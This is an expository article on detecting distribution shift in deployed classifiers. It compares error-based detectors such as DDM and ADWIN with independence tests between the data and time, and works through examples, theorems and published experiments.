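# Detecting distribution shift in deployed machine-learning models with independence tests

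## Background: changing data, deployed models and statistical tests

Distribution shift is a change in the data that a machine-learning model receives, relative to the data it was trained on. The model is often a classifier, which takes a description of an item (the input, X) and assigns the item to one of a fixed set of classes (the label, Y). A bank's fraud model, for example, takes the amount, place and time of a card payment and labels the payment "fraudulent" or "genuine". Its developers train it on past payments with known labels, test it on others that they set aside, and then deploy it to classify new payments as they come in.

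The check on past payments holds for new ones only if both come from the same source. Classical machine learning assumes that every data point, in training, testing and use, is an independent draw from one probability distribution. Drift is a change in that distribution over time. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of methods for monitoring changing data, gives each data point i its own distribution Dᵢ. The classical assumption is then that Dᵢ = Dⱼ for every pair of points, and drift means that Dᵢ ≠ Dⱼ for some pair.

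Ordinary events cause distribution shift. Shoppers buy different things in December than in July, so an online shop's data change with the season. A temperature sensor in a factory ages and reads a little higher each month. A music service opens in a new country, where users listen at other hours and to other songs. Software faults can produce similar-looking changes in the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed database join that fills users' activity counts with zeros, as if people had stopped listening. In medicine, a *Request For Public Comment* (2025) from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure. It adds that developers evaluate many AI-enabled devices on past data or fixed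 benchmarks, which don't reliably predict performance under changing conditions.

### Virtual and real drift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X). P(X) describes which inputs occur and how often, and P(Y | X) gives the probability of each label for a given input. Virtual drift is a change in P(X), and real drift is a change in P(Y | X).

*Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) illustrates both kinds of drift with a news reader. Suppose a model predicts which articles a reader will open, and this reader opens 80% of sports articles and 10% of political ones. Virtual drift occurs if an election approaches and politics grows from 30% to 60% of the articles on offer while the reader's habits stay the same. Real drift occurs if the mix of articles stays the same but the reader becomes more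 interested in politics and opens half of the political articles. A model that still predicts 10% would then be wrong about every political article.

Virtual drift can also harm a model's performance. *CaDrift* (2026) gives the example of a vision model trained mostly on images from dry days, which may recognise cars less reliably in snow even though what counts as a car does not depend on the weather. A change in the inputs that leaves the rule from inputs to labels fixed is usually called covariate shift. Many authors call virtual drift "data drift" and keep "concept drift" for real drift, but others use "concept drift" for both, so readers have to check each paper's definitions.

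Medical papers often add another category, label shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Its example is the seasonal rise and fall of flu. In the terms above, label shift usually involves both virtual and real drift. In January, more patients arrive with a cough, and a patient with a cough is more likely to have flu.

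### How drift unfolds over time

Drifts also differ in how long they take. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift's width as the distance between its start and end points. Abrupt drift has zero width because the distribution changes at a single moment, as when a machine breaks or a pandemic suddenly changes what people buy.

Gradual and incremental drift both take time, and their names are easy to mix up. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and the probability that a data point comes from the new one rises from 0 to 1. This happens, for example, when a factory replaces its sensors one by one with a different model. In incremental drift, a single distribution moves through intermediate states, like the readings of an ageing sensor. (The journal version of the Bielefeld survey, *One or two things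 we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024), gives the description of gradual drift under the name "incremental"; the 2023 version has the usual definitions.) In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, most often with the seasons.

Gradual and incremental drift are harder to detect than abrupt drift. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), abrupt drift creates a sharp signal, while the slower forms can stay below a detector's threshold for long periods.

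### Labels that come late or never

An operator can monitor a classifier by comparing its predictions with the true labels, but in many applications those labels arrive late or never. A bank learns that a payment was fraudulent when the customer disputes it, days or weeks later, and a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the example of credit applications, where the lender finds out who repays only among the applicants it accepted. The model's own decisions therefore determine which of its errors the lender can count. If labels are only late, and the delay is unrelated to the case, the measured error rate is out of date but otherwise sound. It can also be biased if the decision or the label itself affects which labels arrive.

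In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated how late labels delay the detection of drift. They built a simulator from survey data on mental health in the technology industry and trained a classifier to predict whether a person seeks treatment. Over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each, they gradually halved the strength of the link between treatment and how much a person's condition interferes with work. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.69. A monitor that raised an alarm when precision dropped by more than five points first did so at step 6 with immediate labels, at step 10 with labels a week late, and not at all with labels a month late. The last result is partly because the simulation was short, since the labels from step 6 would have arrived around step 24. By then, however, the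 classifier would have been making worse predictions for a month.

Inputs, by contrast, are available at once, so P(X) is the natural distribution to monitor, and sometimes the only one, but monitoring it can miss real drift. The drift in this simulation was purely real, with the inputs unchanged by design, and none of the input monitors that Lafrance and colleagues tried gave a reliable alarm. Solozobov found a similar limit in an experiment on about 590,000 online transactions with artificial drift. A combination of label-free indicators detected the drift in every monitoring window when the inputs changed, but missed it when only the rule from inputs to labels changed. No refinement of the method can fix this, because unchanged inputs contain no information about a change in the rule. Input monitors can therefore detect virtual drift, and real drift only when virtual drift accompanies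 it.

### Hypothesis tests

Two weeks of payments never look exactly alike, even when the underlying distribution is the same, so an operator can use a hypothesis test to tell drift from ordinary sampling variation. In drift detection, the null hypothesis is usually that the distribution has stayed the same. The operator computes a test statistic, a number that measures how far the data are from what would be expected under the null hypothesis, and converts it into a p-value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability that the statistic would have been at least as large as its observed value if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the test, were correct. The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value is at or below a cut-off that the operator fixed in advance, usually 0.05.

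Suppose half of a music service's users listened on phones when the service trained its model, and a monitor now counts the phone users among 100 randomly chosen users each day. The null hypothesis is that the share is still one half, and the statistic is the distance of the count from 50. On a day with 61 phone users, the distance is 11. The p-value is the probability of a distance of 11 or more, in either direction, if the share is still one half. It is 0.035, so the monitor raises an alarm. With 60 phone users, the p-value would be 0.057 and there would be no alarm.

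Such a test can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, which here has a probability of 3.5% on any given day, or about one false alarm a month. It can also miss a drift that has occurred. If the share of phone users rises to 60%, for example, the count reaches 61 on only 46% of days. This 46% is the test's power, the probability that it detects a drift that is present. Power depends on the size of the drift and the amount of data. With 1,000 users a day instead of 100, the power against the same drift is above 99.9%. A stricter cut-off reduces both false alarms and power. More data increase power at the same cut-off but take longer to collect.

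Running more tests also produces more false alarms. In the mental-health simulation, Lafrance and colleagues tested 22 input features at each of 21 points in time (the starting point and the 20 steps). Of these 462 tests, about 23 would be expected to give p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. At least one feature fell below 0.05 at nine of the 21 points, although the simulated drift did not change the inputs. Age accounted for eight of those nine cases. Every comparison used the same reference data, so a reference sample that was unrepresentative by chance or slightly ill-matched could explain all eight.

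The p-value invites misreading, and Greenland and colleagues list 25 common misinterpretations of p-values and related quantities. Several matter to anyone who runs a monitor:

- A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that there is a 1% chance that nothing has changed. The calculation takes the null hypothesis as true from the start, so it cannot yield the probability of that hypothesis.
- A large p-value does not show that the distribution is stable. There may simply have been too few data.
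- A small p-value does not show that the change is large. With 100,000 users a day, a rise in the share of phone users from 50% to 51% would almost certainly trigger the alarm, and would hardly matter to most models.
- A small p-value can also come from the failure of some other assumption. If many of the day's 100 users belong to one university, they are not independent draws, and the count will stray from 50 more often than the calculation allows.

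Non-parametric tests also depend on random sampling, although they do not assume that the data follow a distribution of a given form, such as the normal.

### Two-sample tests and independence tests

The phone example compared one batch of data with a known figure. In practice, the operator rarely knows the original distribution and has only a sample from it. A two-sample test takes two sets of data, say one from before deployment and one from last week, and its null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution. Dolin and colleagues propose such tests as the standard way to monitor medical AI. According to a review they cite, only 9% of the AI-based tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

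An independence test takes a single set of data in which every item has two attributes, and its null hypothesis is that knowing one attribute tells nothing about the other. For drift detection the attributes are the data point X and its time stamp T. They are independent if, for every set A of possible inputs and every stretch W of time,

P(X in A and T in W) = P(X in A) · P(T in W).

The news reader's articles show how the two tests relate. Suppose that 30 of 100 articles in the first week are political, and 60 of 100 in the second. A two-sample test compares the 30 with the 60. For an independence test, the operator pools all 200 articles and labels each with its week. Politics makes up 45% of the pool and the second week 50%, so if topic and week were independent, about 22.5% of the articles, or 45, would be both political and from the second week. The actual number is 60, so knowing that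 an article comes from the second week raises the probability that it is political from 45% to 60%.

If the data are labelled only by which of two weeks they come from, a two-sample test and an independence test use the same information. If time is recorded more finely, a two-sample test still requires a person or an algorithm to choose a split point between "before" and "after". An independence test can use the exact time of each data point instead.

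The approach goes back to Fabian Hinder, André Artelt and Barbara Hammer at Bielefeld University in Germany. Most earlier work on drift concerned supervised learning, where labels are available. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, a widely cited 2014 survey by Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, still described concept drift primarily as a change in the relation between the inputs and the target. Most detectors compared two windows of data, and the popular ones compared a model's prediction errors. In a 2019 preprint, *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, Hinder, Artelt and Hammer proved that, under mild conditions, a stream drifts exactly when data and time are dependent, and they built a first detector on that result. Their 2020 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Towards Non-Parametric Drift Detection via Dynamic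 Adapting Window Independence Drift Detection (DAWIDD)*, presented a detector that uses independence tests and needs neither a classifier nor its errors.

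## Deciding what to watch: why the error rate can miss a shift

If true labels arrive promptly, an operator can monitor a classifier by recording a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one. This reduces data of any kind to a single stream of zeros and ones. The average of the stream is the error rate, and a rise in it suggests that something has changed. Error-based detectors check for such a rise automatically. They need little computation and work with any classifier. But the error rate depends on the model as well as the data, and some shifts leave it unchanged.

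### How DDM and ADWIN work

In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which raises an alarm when the error rate climbs too far above its past minimum. After i predictions, DDM computes the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). It stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest, and compares the current sum with two thresholds:

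- If pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2·s_min, DDM issues a warning and starts to store the incoming data points.
- If pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3·s_min, it declares drift and trains a new model on the points stored since the warning.

If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a classifier has made 200 errors in 1,000 predictions, and pᵢ + sᵢ is at its lowest so far. Then p_min is 0.20 and s_min is about 0.013, which puts the warning threshold at 0.225 and the drift threshold at 0.238. The data then change, and the classifier gets 40% of new points wrong. If the errors arrive at exactly that rate, DDM issues a warning after about 70 points and declares drift after about 150. DDM is slower after a long stable period, because pᵢ averages over all predictions since the last reset. After 10,000 stable predictions instead of 1,000, it would take about 420 points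 to detect the same change.

DDM assumes that a learning model's error rate falls as the model trains on more data if the distribution stays the same, so it reacts only when the error rate rises. In the 2004 tests, it worked well on abrupt changes in the rule that maps inputs to labels. On STAGGER, an artificial stream in which the rule for classifying coloured shapes changes twice, a neural network's final error rate was 0.2% with DDM and 35.1% without it. On census data from a single point in time, where no drift was expected, DDM raised no alarm.

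ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, comes from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It keeps a window of recent errors and adjusts the length of the window to the data, so the operator doesn't have to guess how fast the data will change. Whenever a new error value arrives, ADWIN considers every way of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁ values. It compares the mean errors of the two parts and declares drift if they differ by more than

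ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = n₀n₁/n.

The operator chooses δ, which limits the rate of false alarms. After an alarm, ADWIN drops the oldest values until no split shows a difference above the threshold.

With δ = 0.01 and a window of 1,000 values, ADWIN detects a change in the middle of the window only if the mean error differs by at least 16 percentage points between the two halves. If only the last 100 values come after the change, the required difference is 27 points. For a change in the middle of a 10,000-value window, it is 5.5 points. ADWIN can therefore detect a large change quickly but needs many values to detect a small one. Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on its false positives and false negatives, but only for changes in the mean of the stream it receives. If that stream consists of errors, the bounds don't cover shifts that leave the mean error unchanged.

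Many later detectors vary these two designs. EDDM measures the distance between consecutive errors. HDDM replaces DDM's normal approximation with Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution of bounded values. KSWIN compares the whole distributions of older and newer values instead of only their means.

A recent evaluation suggests that the choice of detector often matters less than how the model adapts after an alarm. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) compared 15 methods in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, using six artificial and two real streams and a window of 50 points. They measured the ROC-AUC of the classifier that each method kept up to date, not the accuracy of the alarms. With a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, each of the six window-based detectors averaged about 0.60 on the artificial streams. The best method overall, an adaptive random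 forest, averaged 0.94 on the same streams. It runs a detector such as ADWIN on each of its trees and trains replacement trees in the background.

On four of the six artificial streams, the classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.54 with the window-based detectors, close to chance, while the forest scored at least 0.96. Retraining on so few points may partly explain the low scores. The scores on the real streams are less informative because they are almost identical across unrelated detectors.

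### A shift that leaves the error rate unchanged

The 2019 preprint by Hinder and colleagues describes a simple drift that error-based detectors cannot detect. The data form two clusters, one on the left and one on the right, each containing points from both classes. Suppose, for illustration, that each cluster has 100 points, with 80 from class 0 and 20 from class 1 on the left, and the reverse on the right. The classifier separates the clusters with a vertical line, predicting class 0 on the left and class 1 on the right. It misclassifies 20 points on each side, so its error rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

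Now all class-1 points move straight up, parallel to the line, so none of them crosses it. The classifier still misclassifies the 20 class-1 points on the left and the 20 class-0 points on the right, so the error rate is still 20%. Every new point has the same probability of error as before, so DDM and ADWIN have no change to detect. But the two classes now lie at different heights, and a retrained classifier could separate them with a horizontal line and make no errors.

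The error rate can also miss a change in a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a bank's fraud model relies on the amount of each payment, and fraudsters keep the amounts the same but move their payments to the early morning, when customers rarely pay. The model catches as many frauds as before, so its error rate doesn't change. A model that also used the time of day would catch nearly all of them, but an operator who retrains only after an error-based alarm won't train one.

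This drift is both virtual and real. Half of the points now lie in a region that used to be empty, so P(X) has changed. P(Y | X) has changed too, since a point at the lower left used to have a 20% chance of belonging to class 1 and now has no chance. Because P(X) has changed, a test on the inputs and their time stamps could detect the drift without labels.

### Why no model's errors reveal every drift

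In the example, a newly trained classifier would at least have exposed the drift, because its error rate would have dropped to zero. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023), proved that even this does not always work. They asked when the loss of a model, such as its error rate, changes together with the rule from inputs to labels. There are four cases:

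| | No real drift | Real drift |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss stays the same** | The detector is rightly silent | The model is too simple to register the change, and the detector misses it |
| **Loss changes** | The model is too simple to fit all inputs at once, and virtual drift brings in inputs that it handles badly | The detector rightly raises an alarm |

In both problem cases, the model isn't flexible enough for the data. To make this precise, the paper compares the best single model for the whole stream with the best model at each time. Let L_T(h) be the loss of model h at time T, and L(h) its loss over the whole stream. A class of models has "model drift" if

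E[ min L_T(h) ] < min L(h),

where each minimum runs over all models h in the class and the expectation runs over time. In words, the average loss is lower if the operator may switch models over time. For a class flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, with squared error as the loss, Hinder and colleagues show that model drift occurs exactly when there is real drift. In principle, then, a sufficiently flexible model could reveal real drift through its loss. But a model that has to learn from a limited amount of data usually needs a limit on its flexibility.

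The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is a standard measure of that flexibility. It is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. They can produce all eight possible labellings of three points that don't lie on one line, but no set of four points allows all 16. For example, no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

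The paper's "no free lunch" theorem states that every class with a finite VC dimension d can miss real drift and can also have model drift when there is no real drift. On any set of more than 4(d + 1) possible inputs, there is a stream whose real drift changes neither the best model nor its error rate. If the class contains more than 2^d classifiers, there is also a stream on at most d + 1 inputs where the class has model drift without real drift.

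The proof for the missed drift is a counting argument. A set of m inputs has 2^m possible labellings. By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension d can produce at most (em/d)^d of them, where e ≈ 2.718. A classifier makes between 0 and m errors on m equally frequent inputs, so there are m + 1 possible error counts. There are therefore at most (em/d)^d · (m + 1) combinations of a best classifier and its error count, which is fewer than 2^m for large enough m.

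With straight-line classifiers, 17 inputs have 131,072 possible labellings but at most about 65,800 combinations of best line and number of errors, so at least two labellings must share both. If the first half of a stream uses one of these labellings and the second half uses the other, the rule from inputs to labels changes, but the best line and its error rate stay the same.

The square shows the opposite failure. Suppose the labels of its corners never change, but only three of the corners occur in the first half of the stream. A straight line can classify those three correctly, but no straight line can classify all four. In the second half, only the fourth corner occurs, so a line that was right about the first three is now always wrong. The error rate jumps from 0 to 100% without any real drift. The resulting alarm is false for someone looking for real drift, though the model's operator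 would still want to know about the errors.

These proofs show that such streams exist, but not that they are common. How vulnerable a monitor is to this problem also depends on the type of model. According to *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022), virtual drift alone can make it necessary to discard old training data for support vector machines and linear regression, but not for decision trees or k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a point using the training points closest to it. A decision tree, for example, can classify all four corners of the square correctly.

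More flexible models don't remove the difficulty altogether. Detecting real drift amounts to testing whether label and time are independent given the input, and no useful test of that kind works for every distribution. For drift in the inputs alone, or in inputs and labels together, there are universal detectors, which can distinguish drift from no drift on any stream if they receive enough data. To detect real drift, the operator has to make assumptions about the data, such as a normal distribution, or choose a model that suits the expected changes.

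### An experiment with known drifts

Hinder and colleagues also tested how often these mismatches occur in practice. They first applied six error-based detectors to models that stayed fixed. Only ADWIN, EDDM and KSWIN raised any alarms, and ADWIN and EDDM had very high rates of false alarms.

For a more realistic test, they built streams from six blocks of 250 points each and let the models learn as the data arrived. Three of the data sets in the published results are artificial (RBF, SEA and STAGGER), and three are real (electricity prices, forest cover types and weather). They shuffled the real data to remove unknown drifts and then added their own. Real drift, together with virtual drift, occurred only between the third and fourth blocks. The other boundaries had virtual drift only. (The paper's text describes the first boundary as free of drift, but its results table counts four virtual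 drifts and one real one, which makes five in all.)

The score was F1, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real drifts that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Only an alarm in the first half of the fourth block counted as correct. This puts an unsupervised detector, which does not use a model's errors, at a disadvantage. A perfect one would raise an alarm at all five boundaries, because the distribution changes at each of them. Its recall would be 1, but only one of its five alarms would count, so its precision would be 0.2 and its F1 score 0.33. (With only four drifts, as in the paper's text, it would be 0.40.)

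The comparison included eight combinations of a learning method with an error-based detector. It also included ShapeDD, an unsupervised detector from the same group, which looks for a characteristic pattern in the distance between neighbouring windows. The table gives means over 200 runs. The last three columns show how many of the seven half-blocks without a drift contained an alarm.

| Data set | Best error-based F1 | ShapeDD F1 | DDM: drift-free alarms | ADWIN: drift-free alarms | ShapeDD: drift-free alarms |
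|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.73 | 0.36 | 5.38 | 3.91 | 0.21 |
| Forest | 0.23 | 0.29 | 5.34 | 2.50 | 0.14 |
| RBF | 0.47 | 0.45 | 5.24 | 4.08 | 0.14 |
| SEA | 0.19 | 0.35 | 3.98 | 1.74 | 0.04 |
| STAGGER | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 2.59 | 0.18 |
| Weather | 0.52 | 0.41 | 5.20 | 4.30 | 0.18 |

The best error-based combination beat ShapeDD on four of the six data sets: electricity, RBF, STAGGER and weather. But an operator would have had to know in advance which combination to choose. On electricity and weather, only two of the eight combinations beat ShapeDD, and on RBF only one did. STAGGER was easy for almost all of them. On SEA, the combinations that raised few false alarms also missed nearly every real drift.

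Several combinations scored badly because they raised many alarms when nothing had changed. On four data sets, DDM raised false alarms in more than five of the seven drift-free half-blocks. KSWIN, another error-based detector, never averaged more than 0.30 out of seven with a single model. The DDM and ADWIN figures in the table come from ensembles, which have more chances to raise a false alarm because they contain several models and detectors. With a single model, ADWIN's figure for electricity falls from 3.91 to 1.03.

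ShapeDD's F1 scores exceed 0.33 on five data sets partly because it missed many of the virtual drifts. On the electricity data it detected about two of the four, and missing the others raised its score even though ShapeDD is designed to detect them. It also rarely raised an alarm when there was no drift, which is more convincing evidence in its favor.

### The case for watching performance

Many practitioners would call an alarm about a harmless shift a mistake. In *Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling*, Harel, Crammer and colleagues (2014) give the example of a damaged sensor whose readings have little to do with the label. The inputs have changed, but a monitor should ignore this because needless retraining discards useful data. They therefore define drift as a change in a model's loss, and compare the loss on the newest data with the loss after randomly reshuffling old and new data.

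Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) argue in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* that P(Y | X) is not directly observable in a real stream, so an operator has to infer a change in it from a model's performance. In their view, only a fall in performance calls for action, and an improvement should not trigger an alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) similarly tests the null hypothesis that no harmful shift has occurred, which allows the distribution to change as long as the model's loss does not rise too far.

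Recent experiments support the claim that input drift is a poor guide to harm. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared three monitors for a model that processes radio signals, which tracked the model's estimation error, its inputs and its internal activations, respectively. Each monitor was set to a false-alarm rate of 5% under reference conditions. The paper classed a window as harmful if its squared error was at least 1.5 times the reference value, and as benign if it was at most 1.2 times that value.

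| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in benign windows |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | 82% | 9% |
| Activations | 58% | 34% |
| Inputs | 38% | 31% |

The input monitor was hardly more likely to raise an alarm in a harmful window than in a benign one. Averaging over five windows helped the error monitor, which then raised alarms in 96% of harmful windows and 8% of benign ones. Averaging increased the input monitor's alarm rate in benign windows to 53%, because more data gave it more power to detect changes, including harmless ones. The comparison somewhat favours the error monitor because it defines harm by the quantity that monitor tracks, but that is also the quantity the operator of such a model cares about.

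A shift can even improve accuracy. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, the model becomes more accurate on census income data after a substantial change in the inputs. Leest and colleagues also describe the link between feature drift and performance loss as weak, and note that practitioners still rely on feature drift because labels are late or incomplete.

The two sides reach different conclusions, but Iovine and colleagues also accept that error-based detection depends on the learner, and the dependence is strong in their own data. On a stream with gradual drift, DDM raised a false alarm about once in 238,000 points when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier (a simple model that treats the features as independent within each class), but about once in 1,400 points with a Hoeffding tree. DDM was the best of three detectors with naive Bayes and the worst with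 the tree on a score that combines false alarms, delay and missed drifts.

To limit this effect, they ran their main comparison, of ten detectors on 16 data sets, with a simple classifier that divides the inputs into a grid and predicts the most common recent label in each cell. In that comparison, ADWIN found the most drifts but raised more false alarms, while DDM was slow and raised few. In the 2023 experiment, DDM raised the most false alarms, which is further evidence that a detector's performance with one learner is a poor predictor of its performance with another.

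The two groups differ first in their goals. Iovine and colleagues want to keep a classifier accurate. Hinder and colleagues also consider systems where the goal is to detect the drift itself, such as a water network where a change in the sensor data may indicate a leak. The model there is only a tool for monitoring the network, and a leak matters whether or not the model's predictions get worse.

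The main disagreement is over whether a shift can call for action when the model performs as well as before. The moved clusters are a strong reason to think it can, even for an operator who cares only about accuracy. In that case performance does not fall, so the rule of Iovine and colleagues requires no alarm, and the model keeps making errors that retraining would remove. But most harmless shifts offer no such gain, and an operator who investigates all of them will waste a lot of time.

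Errors may rise only after the distribution has changed, according to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of monitoring for digital twins, which are computer models kept in step with a physical system. The review names gradual drift and covariate shift as the cases where this delay is most likely. Late labels add to the delay.

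An operator who has prompt labels and cares mainly about accuracy should therefore start with the error rate and use a detector tested with the actual model. If labels are late, or if changes in the underlying process matter in themselves, the operator also has to watch the data distribution. Hinder and colleagues propose a way to combine the approaches when labels are available. An unsupervised detector monitors inputs and labels together, since their joint distribution changes exactly when there is virtual drift, real drift or both. At each change point it finds, a second test checks whether the rule from inputs to labels has changed.

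## Stating the question: does the data depend on time?

A test for drift needs a more precise null hypothesis than "the data have not changed." The background section defines drift as Dᵢ ≠ Dⱼ for some pair of data points, but this depends on which points are in the sample. Suppose a website has different visitors by day and by night. A sample of one visit from each noon has no drift, because every visit comes from the same distribution. A sample of one visit from each hour does have drift, even though both samples come from the same website and the same month. Hinder and colleagues therefore define drift as a property of the process that produces the data.

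### The drift process

A drift process consists of a distribution P_T of the times at which data points arrive and, for each time t, a distribution D_t of the data points that arrive at t. Drawing T from P_T and then X from D_T gives a data point with its time stamp, (X, T).

The process has drift if two times S and T, drawn independently from P_T, have a positive probability of having different data distributions:

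P(D_S ≠ D_T) > 0.

This definition ignores times at which no data can arrive. If a clinic scans patients only between 8 am and 6 pm, P_T assigns zero probability to the night, so it doesn't matter what the scanner would have recorded at 3 am.

The model also assumes that data points are drawn independently. In the 2024 version of their survey, Hinder and colleagues contrast a stream of ballots with an object's temperature. Each ballot is a separate draw, and the distribution of votes matters more than any single vote. The object has only one temperature at a time, and each reading is close to the last. A test that assumes independent draws can raise an alarm on such readings just because neighbouring values are similar.

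### Drift is dependence on time

The central theorem states that a process has no drift exactly when the data X and the time T are independent. The proof is short if there are only finitely many times, each with a positive probability p_t. For any set A of possible data points, the two-step draw gives

P(X in A and T = t) = p_t · D_t(A).

Suppose first that there is no drift, so every D_t is the same distribution D. Then P(X in A) = D(A), and the right-hand side equals P(T = t) · P(X in A). Summing over the times in any set W shows that T and X are independent.

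Now suppose X and T are independent. The left-hand side then equals p_t · P(X in A). Dividing both sides by p_t gives D_t(A) = P(X in A). Since P(X in A) doesn't depend on t, D_t is the same at every time, and there is no drift.

In continuous time, each moment usually has probability zero, so we cannot divide by p_t and must average over stretches of time instead. If X and T are independent, the average of D_t(A) over any set of times with positive probability is P(X in A), so D_t(A) equals P(X in A) except on a set of times with probability zero. These exceptional times may depend on A, and together the exceptions for infinitely many sets A could have positive probability. This problem does not arise if each data point is a list of d numbers, because countably many boxes determine a distribution on such data, and countably many sets of probability zero together have probability zero. The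 general theorem, which Hinder and colleagues proved in their 2019 preprint, therefore holds only up to differences that no sample could reveal, such as a distribution that differs only at the exact instant of noon.

The theorem applies to whatever the operator includes in X. If X contains a transaction number that counts upwards, X and T are always dependent, and the test will raise an alarm even on a stable stream. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), which presents a monitor that reports the type of drift along with the alarm, warns that such features have to be left out.

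### Two periods, several sites

A two-sample test is the special case in which T takes only two values, 0 for "before" and 1 for "after". Let p be the probability of "after". Then

P(X in A and T = 1) − P(X in A) · P(T = 1) = p(1 − p) · (D₁(A) − D₀(A)).

The left-hand side measures the departure from independence, and the right-hand side is a constant times the difference between the two samples, so the departure is zero exactly when the difference is. For the news reader's two weeks of articles, the right-hand side is 0.25 · 0.30 = 0.075, the gap between the actual 30% and the 22.5% expected under independence.

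*Universally Consistent K-Sample Tests via Dependence Measures* (2019) uses this equivalence to turn independence tests into tests for differences between two or more samples. If an independence test detects every kind of dependence given enough data, the resulting test also detects every difference between samples. An independence test and a two-sample test can also give the same p-value, as permutation tests do with distance covariance (a measure of dependence) and the energy statistic (a measure of the difference between two samples).

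But reducing time to two values can hide drift. Suppose the share of phone users on four consecutive days is 40%, 60%, 40% and 60%. The first two days and the last two both average 50%, so comparing them shows no change. Hinder and colleagues give a similar example, in which the mean of a normal distribution follows a sine wave and each window covers a whole number of periods. They also proved that if there is drift, at least one split point has different average distributions before and after it. In the phone example, splitting after the first day compares 40% with 53%. But the operator has to find that split, while an independence test can use the day itself as T. Two values are enough if the operator already knows when a change would have happened, for example at a software update.

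The proof for finitely many times didn't use their order, so T doesn't have to be time. It can be the hospital that a scan comes from, the machine that made a part, or, as the 2024 survey mentions, a node of a computer network. The test then checks whether the data differ between hospitals, machines or nodes.

### Inputs, labels or both

So far, X has stood for whatever data the operator has. If the data consist of inputs X and labels Y, the operator can test three different null hypotheses:

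| Null hypothesis | Drift that violates it | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|
| X is independent of T | Virtual drift | No |
| The pair (X, Y) is independent of T | Any drift | Yes |
| Y is independent of T given X | Real drift | Yes |

The third hypothesis means that once the input is known, the time stamp carries no further information about the label:

P(Y in B and T in W | X) = P(Y in B | X) · P(T in W | X)

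for every set B of labels and every stretch W of time. Hinder and colleagues proved in their 2023 paper on supervised drift detection that real drift is absent exactly when this condition holds. (The 2023 version of the survey equates real drift with conditional "independence" where it means dependence. The 2024 version has the right word.)

A change in the rule counts as real drift only for inputs that can occur at more than one time. In the earlier example of the square, the fourth corner appeared only in the second half of the stream, so it had no earlier label to compare with. There was therefore no real drift, whatever the corner's label was.

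The pair (X, Y) drifts exactly when there is virtual drift, real drift or both. For inputs and labels with finitely many values, this follows from

P(X = x and Y = y | T = t) = P(X = x | T = t) · P(Y = y | X = x, T = t).

If there is neither virtual nor real drift, the distribution of inputs and the conditional distribution of labels given inputs don't depend on t, so their product, the joint distribution, doesn't either. Conversely, suppose the joint distribution doesn't depend on t. Summing it over all labels gives the distribution of inputs, which therefore doesn't depend on t. Dividing the joint distribution by the distribution of inputs gives the conditional distribution of labels, so that doesn't depend on t either for any input that can occur.

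Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, expresses the same relation in numbers. It uses mutual information, written I, which is zero if two variables are independent and positive otherwise. With T as the period, the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(T; X, Y) = I(T; X) + I(T; Y | X).

The term on the left measures joint drift, and the terms on the right measure virtual and real drift. Neither term on the right can be negative, so their sum is zero only if both are zero.

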